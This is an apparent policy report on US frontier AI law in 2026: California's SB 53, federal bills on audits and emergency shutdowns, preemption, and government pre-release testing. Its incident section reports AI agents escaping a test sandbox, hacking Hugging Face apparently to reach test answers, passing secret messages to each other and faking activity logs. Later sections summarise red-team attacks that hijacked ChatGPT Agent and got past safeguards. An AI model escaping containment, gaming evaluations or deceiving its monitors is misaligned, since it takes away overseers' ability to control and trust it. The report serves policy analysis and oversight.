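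Three such laws passed in about a year, but this doesn't show that the next one will probably pass. Frontier safety bills are few, their opponents are well organised, and the ones that failed quietly are easy to forget. The three successes are still far better than the usual record, since only about one in eight of the roughly 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. Most of those bills had nothing to do with catastrophe. Deepfakes were a common subject, and over half of the states now have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material, while nearly all ban fake intimate images made without consent.

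The one-in-eight rate also applies to a single bill, and sponsors try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-eight chance, an idea would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and 49% in five. But attempts aren't independent. The second can do better because its sponsor has learned what the governor will sign, as Wiener did, or worse because the same opponents are still there. A bill that passes on the second attempt may also be much weaker than the one that failed.

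### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Her uncertainty is notable because her committee had examined the bill and oversees the subject. The committee later listed a hearing on the law for October 27 in *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

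The most detailed outside check concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the law requires. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also commits to assigning each kind a tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards.

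Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Under that policy, it rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, though, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. The text of SB 53 seems to support the Midas Project. It requires a company to summarise the assessments it conducts under its published framework and their results, so an assessment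 under a different policy would comply only if that policy matched the framework. A court might still accept OpenAI's view that the new framework merely explains how its existing practices meet the regulations. If the Attorney General sued over three violations and won, the fines could total at most $3 million.

### How the state learned of the agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, there was an incident of the kind that Wiener's critics had called science fiction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that linked their isolated environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test answers. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy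 and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing.

Other cases soon came out, all of them by routes other than SB 53.

| Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI then traced it to its own tests |
| Unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub | OpenAI disclosed it |
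| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's news, and disclosed what it found |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

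The second reason is open to question. The law's exclusion applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In late August, after Snow's testimony, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Even so, the law would have required a report only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did. The Office of Emergency Services didn't change its position, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

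The state may know more than the public does. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. Developers' incident reports and their summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, so a lack of published reports doesn't show that companies sent none. The first official count, with company details removed, is due on January 1, 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Even so, the state had to use other powers to find out what had happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it among other things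 of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Even if its reporting rules did not apply, its yearly audits might have made a difference. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its conditions. They examined the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been in a stronger position to ask about both. A yearly audit could still have missed a test environment that became dangerous within weeks.

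### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Supporters of transparency laws expect them to reduce risk in two ways, the first of which is by making companies' promises enforceable. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only embarrassment. The Midas Project's complaint shows how enforcement can work now. OpenAI published specific promises, an outsider compared them with what the company released, and a state official can sue over any difference.

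The other way is by informing later laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that such laws ease the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, because they produce evidence about risks while legislators decide what to do next. They don't think policy should stop at SB 53, and they want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

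Sceptics of SB 53 can cite the legislature's own findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily and that the remaining problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting. For those companies, the law mainly made an existing practice compulsory. OpenAI's conduct fits this reading, since it kept assessing its models under the policy it already had.

The law also doesn't stop a company from promising less. The Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, KQED reported. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes such a change to its framework to publish the change and explain it. This may cause some embarrassment, but nobody can reject the explanation. Companies even have a reason to write vaguely. If OpenAI's framework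 had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Companies' lawyers will notice this, so future frameworks may be less specific.

The two sides disagree most directly about verification. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach behind SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to do so and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports ARI, since state agencies receive and review reports but have no power under it to inspect a company or order an audit. In the first year, largely as ARI predicted, journalists and a nonprofit did most of the publicly visible checking.

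The evidence so far suggests that SB 53 removes a small share of catastrophic risk. It could have done more if it had covered near misses, which a state most needs to hear about before a catastrophe. The 2026 incidents informed the debate over later laws, as supporters had hoped, but legislators learned of them from voluntary disclosures and the press. Companies can stop making these disclosures whenever doing so does them too much harm, for example by leading to lawsuits.

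SB 53 may be most valuable as a statute that legislators can amend. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Removing the injury condition for stolen weights and escaped models would take a few lines, and the agency that would receive the reports already exists. Yearly outside audits would cost companies more and probably meet more resistance, but they would fill the gap in verification. Congress could undo all of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

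## The attempt at a US federal law on frontier AI

During 2026, members of Congress proposed increasingly strict rules for frontier developers, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. The hardest question throughout was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The White House wanted it, and most safety groups opposed it. Whether a bill would reduce risk at all depends largely on how it handles preemption.

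### From an executive order to a draft bill

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage those laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

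Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She wrote that she was persuaded by the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). On June 4 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

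The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of this came almost word for word from California's SB 53. The draft went further than SB 53 by requiring audits twice a year by licensed private companies, and by giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and the authority to write detailed rules. In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

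House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal" (Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The advocacy group ARI was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of the preemption.

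### The FRONTIER Act and the "kill switch" bill

Obernolte and Trahan returned in late July with H.R. 9925, a narrower bill that covers only frontier models. The definitions in this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), fix several weaknesses that the summer's incidents had exposed in California's SB 53. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover.

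The bill sets developers' duties according to their revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The spending test covers companies that invest billions before they sell much, which a $500 million revenue test would miss. Large developers must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

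Safeguards are "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. This is more of a standard than any state transparency law sets, but it is a loose one because the benefits grow with the model's abilities. For example, a company that expects its next model to cure diseases could justify a sizeable chance of disaster.

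Officials would write the minimum requirements, which matters because companies can satisfy SB 53 with very little. Bullock cites xAI, whose published framework describes its safety practices in little detail. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could reject such a document. However, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

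In the same week, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

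Reactions to the FRONTIER Act were warmer than in June. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of AI companies, praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI agreed that the act was an improvement, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

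### The Senate talks and the November proposals

By September the most important negotiations were in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and it would impose a duty of care on developers.

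A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The Senate version would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It doesn't specify particular tests or safeguards, so it can still apply as the technology changes. A company also could not satisfy it just by publishing a vague plan and following it. But companies learn what the duty requires only when a regulator or court applies it to a real case. Those cases may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, unless officials can enforce the duty before anyone is harmed.

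The negotiators disagreed most about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), twenty organisations then asked Senate leaders to have the government rather than the companies set the safety standards, to make independent audits mandatory, and to leave states free to go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

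Two House proposals in November moved towards that position. Trahan proposed a revision that would keep stronger state laws and allow corrective orders. On November 19, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text.

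| Proposal | Duties | Who tests or checks | Power to stop a model | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Licensed private auditors | None clearly provided | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, incident reports within 72 hours, audits | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides catastrophic-risk rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
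| Senate talks (September) | Duty of care | In dispute | Government could block certain releases | Not settled | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Outside reviewers | Emergency authority in serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties | States may go further |

Trahan's corrective orders would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, a verifier can recommend changes and the company must reply within 14 days, but it has no clear duty to make them. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But Bullock, discussing a similar clause in the June draft, warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into such language. Without corrective orders, an official who thinks a company's safeguards are poor has few options between a critical report and an emergency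 shutdown.

### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure so far for stopping a model.

1. The Secretary of Commerce learns of a danger. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act on other information.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using the model presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The company gets a chance to respond and to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
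3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access, and it normally extends to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the first one's outputs. It lasts at most 45 days.
4. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
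5. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
6. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and appeal from there. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

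The company can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Anyone who deliberately violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

The procedure protects a company less than it may seem to. The Secretary who issued the order, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, decides the outcome of the hearing. Except on constitutional questions, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, which may take 45 days. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the FRONTIER Act could have ended before any court reviewed it. Anthropic would at least have received the evidence and a list of conditions for lifting the order.

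The evidence requirement is the weakest part of the scheme. The Secretary must apply any methods the Commerce Department has published for judging such risks and attach the results to a final order. If the department has published none, the Secretary needs no technical assessment, so the requirement is lightest when the department knows least. Good methods may take a while to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposed federal framework, pointed out that the framework's risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methodologies that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of licensed verifiers, concedes that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe, and argues that paying private verifiers is the quickest way to build that science.

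Letting the government block releases in advance would put more of the burden on companies. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in September 2025, in a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance and shows no action on the bill after it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

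### Should the government be able to stop a model?

The basic case for the power is that transparency alone can't stop the release of a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company whose own tests show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen may still release it. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can recall them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong after deployment.

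The June episode provides another argument for a federal law, one that appeals even to people who distrust regulators. The government has already blocked a model, using export-control powers that were not designed for the purpose and giving Anthropic no hearing. The Commerce Department restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and had to cut everyone off. Bullock expects more improvised decisions like this if Congress does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. An administration could probably avoid that procedure by citing a different ground, such as a lesser threat to national security.

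Even a well-run agency would make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that officials identify nine of them but also wrongly block 10% of the 90 safe ones. Half of the 18 blocked models would then be safe. If only two in 100 were dangerous, officials would block about ten safe models to catch those two. Whenever dangerous models are rare, most blocks will be wrong unless the tests are very accurate. Losing some weeks of sales is a minor harm compared with a pandemic, so the problem is mainly a reason for short orders and quick hearings. It is a stronger objection to compulsory approval before release, which would delay every model, including the harmless ones, while Chinese developers are close behind.

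An order can also come too late. "Imminent" is a demanding standard, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the November proposals for leaving open what evidence would trigger a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. A power to block releases, as discussed in the Senate talks, would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own tests. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but officials would have needed to learn of the attack during the five days it lasted. Emergency powers are therefore much less useful without fast incident reports and inspectors who have access to the company.

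Large companies might also capture the system. The largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Bullock argues that auditors paid by the companies they audit tend to compete on being easy to deal with unless something restrains them, and that the main restraint in Illinois's audit law is the chance of a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that restraint by making licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Instead, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a model with inadequate safeguards. This might work well, but only if the Under Secretary is strict. Companies could also try to use the power to block models against their rivals. Anthropic said the June controls followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon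 builds its own models. A rival's report may be accurate, but a regulator who depends on such reports will hear mostly about the models that rivals want blocked.

Of the objections, misuse by the government of the day is the hardest to address through procedure. An administration could threaten a company it disliked with an order, and 45 days offline might do serious damage before a court could intervene. Written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and automatic expiry would make such misuse harder to hide, but they wouldn't help if an administration declined to act on a real danger. The Commerce Secretary decides whether to issue an order, and Bullock notes that the current one, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, although his department did impose the June controls. Nothing in the bill lets a court or a state force the Secretary to issue an order.

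On balance, the power seems worth having in the FRONTIER Act's form, with short orders that expire automatically, though earlier access to a court would improve it. The power would do more good if the government first had people who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

### What the states would give up

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company selling the same model in fifty states would rather follow one law, and that the federal government can do things a state can't. Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a complex audit programme for companies based elsewhere, and he expects that serious intervention, if it becomes necessary, will have to be federal. Federal agencies need years to build the expertise, so he wants Congress to start soon, even if the first law is modest.

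A weak federal law could still leave people less protected than no federal law. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that if Congress leaves state laws alone, they would remove 1% of the catastrophic risk in 2027 and more in later years as states strengthen them.

| Share of that year's risk removed | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, no federal law | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Federal law that overrides them | 2% | 2% | 2% |
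| Federal floor, with state laws on top | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In 2027 the overriding law looks like an improvement because it does twice as much as the laws it replaces. By 2029 it does half as much as the states would have done, and if models are more dangerous by then, that loss outweighs the early gain. Bullock makes essentially this objection to the June draft. He thinks the main drawback of preemption is losing the stronger laws that state legislatures would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

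States seem likely to go further. In November, California's governor released recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight of AI companies that go well beyond SB 53. If Congress had passed the June draft, California could not have enforced such rules on model development until the three years were up.

How much state law the June draft would override depends on its wording. Some commentators read the draft as replacing only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks a court would read it more broadly and consider what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Similarly, if a company could comply with a state chatbot law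 only by retraining its model, that law might count as regulating development. Bullock lists Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material among the laws that would almost certainly be preempted.

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a one-for-one exchange, which Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise. It would preempt state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws. A state rule on conduct, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down, also seems to be outside the preempted subjects, though a court might disagree. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law.

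But the bill dropped the three-year limit. States would lose the power to regulate these subjects until Congress restored it, and Congress rarely revisits technology laws quickly. A narrow permanent ban on state laws could do more harm than a broad temporary one. One added sentence could fix this by either setting an end date or letting states exceed the federal standard.

### Will Congress pass anything?

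Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law. A frontier AI bill should have better odds, because the Senate majority leader has negotiated on one and members of both parties have sponsored others. But Obernolte and Trahan are fairly junior, and in July Bullock saw no sign that either had the backing of their party's leaders.

Committees are the first obstacle. Which committees claim a proposal depends partly on which department it would empower. Proposals that rely on the Commerce Department go through the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Cruz's committee in the Senate, while the Lieu–Moran bill would give its shutdown power to Homeland Security. A chair who dislikes a bill can decline to schedule it. Cruz cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said only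 that the committee might hold one.

This Congress has almost no time left to pass a bill, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced. The Democrats won the midterm elections, so control of Congress will change and its committees will get new chairs. This should help bills that do not override state law. The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", so the party may want a stronger bill than Obernolte's. Democrats will still need Republican votes, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

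President Trump's position has shifted and remains hard to predict. In December 2025 his main concern was stopping state regulation. By June 2026 he had ordered voluntary testing of new models before release, and senior officials were considering a licensing system like the one for medicines. He might now sign a law with binding duties, but would probably want preemption of state laws in return, which many Democrats refuse to give. A bill that lets states go further would meet the Democrats' objection but remove much of the reason for the president and the industry to support it.

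The industry has had more money to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to back candidates who favour light, uniform national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These early figures differ by a ratio of about six to one. Money on this scale can frighten individual members of Congress, but it did not stop bills from becoming stricter during the year.

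In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But the question was not about a particular bill, and few people choose a candidate on this issue. Polls like this one probably make it safer for members of Congress to vote for a bill but give committee chairs little reason to move it quickly.

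The incidents of 2026 had a clearer effect. Mythos led Trahan to join the negotiations in April, the June export controls convinced many commentators that the government needed a proper procedure, and the "kill switch" bill appeared days after news of the Hugging Face attack. The June draft included no clear power to stop a model, but all the main proposals after it did. So far, the incidents have affected the bills members propose much more than the laws they pass. Another serious incident in 2027 could speed up legislation, or lead the president to act alone again.

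For the next Congress, which runs until January 2029, a rough guess might be a 60% chance that the main committees approve a serious bill, a 50% chance that both chambers then agree on one text, and a 70% chance that the president then signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Together, these give the bill about a 21% chance of becoming law. The middle step is the hardest to estimate because it depends mostly on a deal over preemption. The preemption clause may also be the best place for a campaigner to work. A group that changed the clause from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, in a bill that was going to pass anyway, could do more good than one that made a bill with a permanent ceiling slightly more likely to pass.

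## Government testing of models before release

While Congress debated making testing compulsory, the executive branch set up a voluntary scheme that needed no new law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before other organisations get them. Testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and the developer can then fix the problems they find.

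### What government testers have found

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department announced an American one the same week. In 2025 the two governments renamed them the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute began with far more money. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. The June draft of a federal law would have given CAISI $100 million a year.

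Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements, so neither can make a company hand over a model. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The best evidence that this kind of testing changes products comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. It found two previously unknown flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself. About half the time, the combination let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website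 where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. It also let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI, OpenAI fixed software problems, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the automated filters that block harmful requests. By the end, an attack that worked on all types of harmful request required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack succeeded.

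These are OpenAI's own accounts, and companies are more likely to publicise flaws they fixed than flaws they didn't. Still, the accounts are specific enough to show that outside testers found things OpenAI had missed. They also show how long the work can take. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week for three months, whereas the new order offers the government at most 30 days.

### How the order works

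The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out four steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberspace, and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
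3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. A developer can decline at any step, and the order expressly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order leaves unclear which agencies have the resources to build the benchmark.

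The order moved the centre of American testing from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency, and the work became less public. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but did not disclose its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still not public (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials briefed companies the day after the announcement, and only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).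 The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Nobody outside the process could then say which models it covered or whether it let companies share those models with foreign governments.

### The first models to go through

The US government had early access to Anthropic's models before it imposed export controls on them in June, so the case helps show how much early access achieves. Quartz reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An Amazon report describing a much narrower trick led to the controls three days after launch.

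Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the trick was minor. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and write code exploiting one of them, but every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, users lost some convenience for very little extra safety. The government never published its order, so its side of the argument is missing.

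Testers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon trick would have scored low on at least the first of these. Testing seems to need a scale like this to lead to consistent decisions.

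Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, twelve days after the limited one began.

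GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. OpenAI rated it "critical" for hacking, and it was the first big release after officials had finished the framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. The government has published no results, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's new protections were good enough or the testers missed something.

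UK AISI tested Astra too, but Anthropic reportedly withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out. If the secret American framework discourages sharing with allies, it may be keeping some of the world's most experienced testers from examining new models. Anthropic may also have had its own reason, and either way the British government had no power to require access.

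### One official sets the standard and applies it

Under the order, the Director of the NSA both sets the threshold for review and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside that office can then catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes review unless the office notices its own error.

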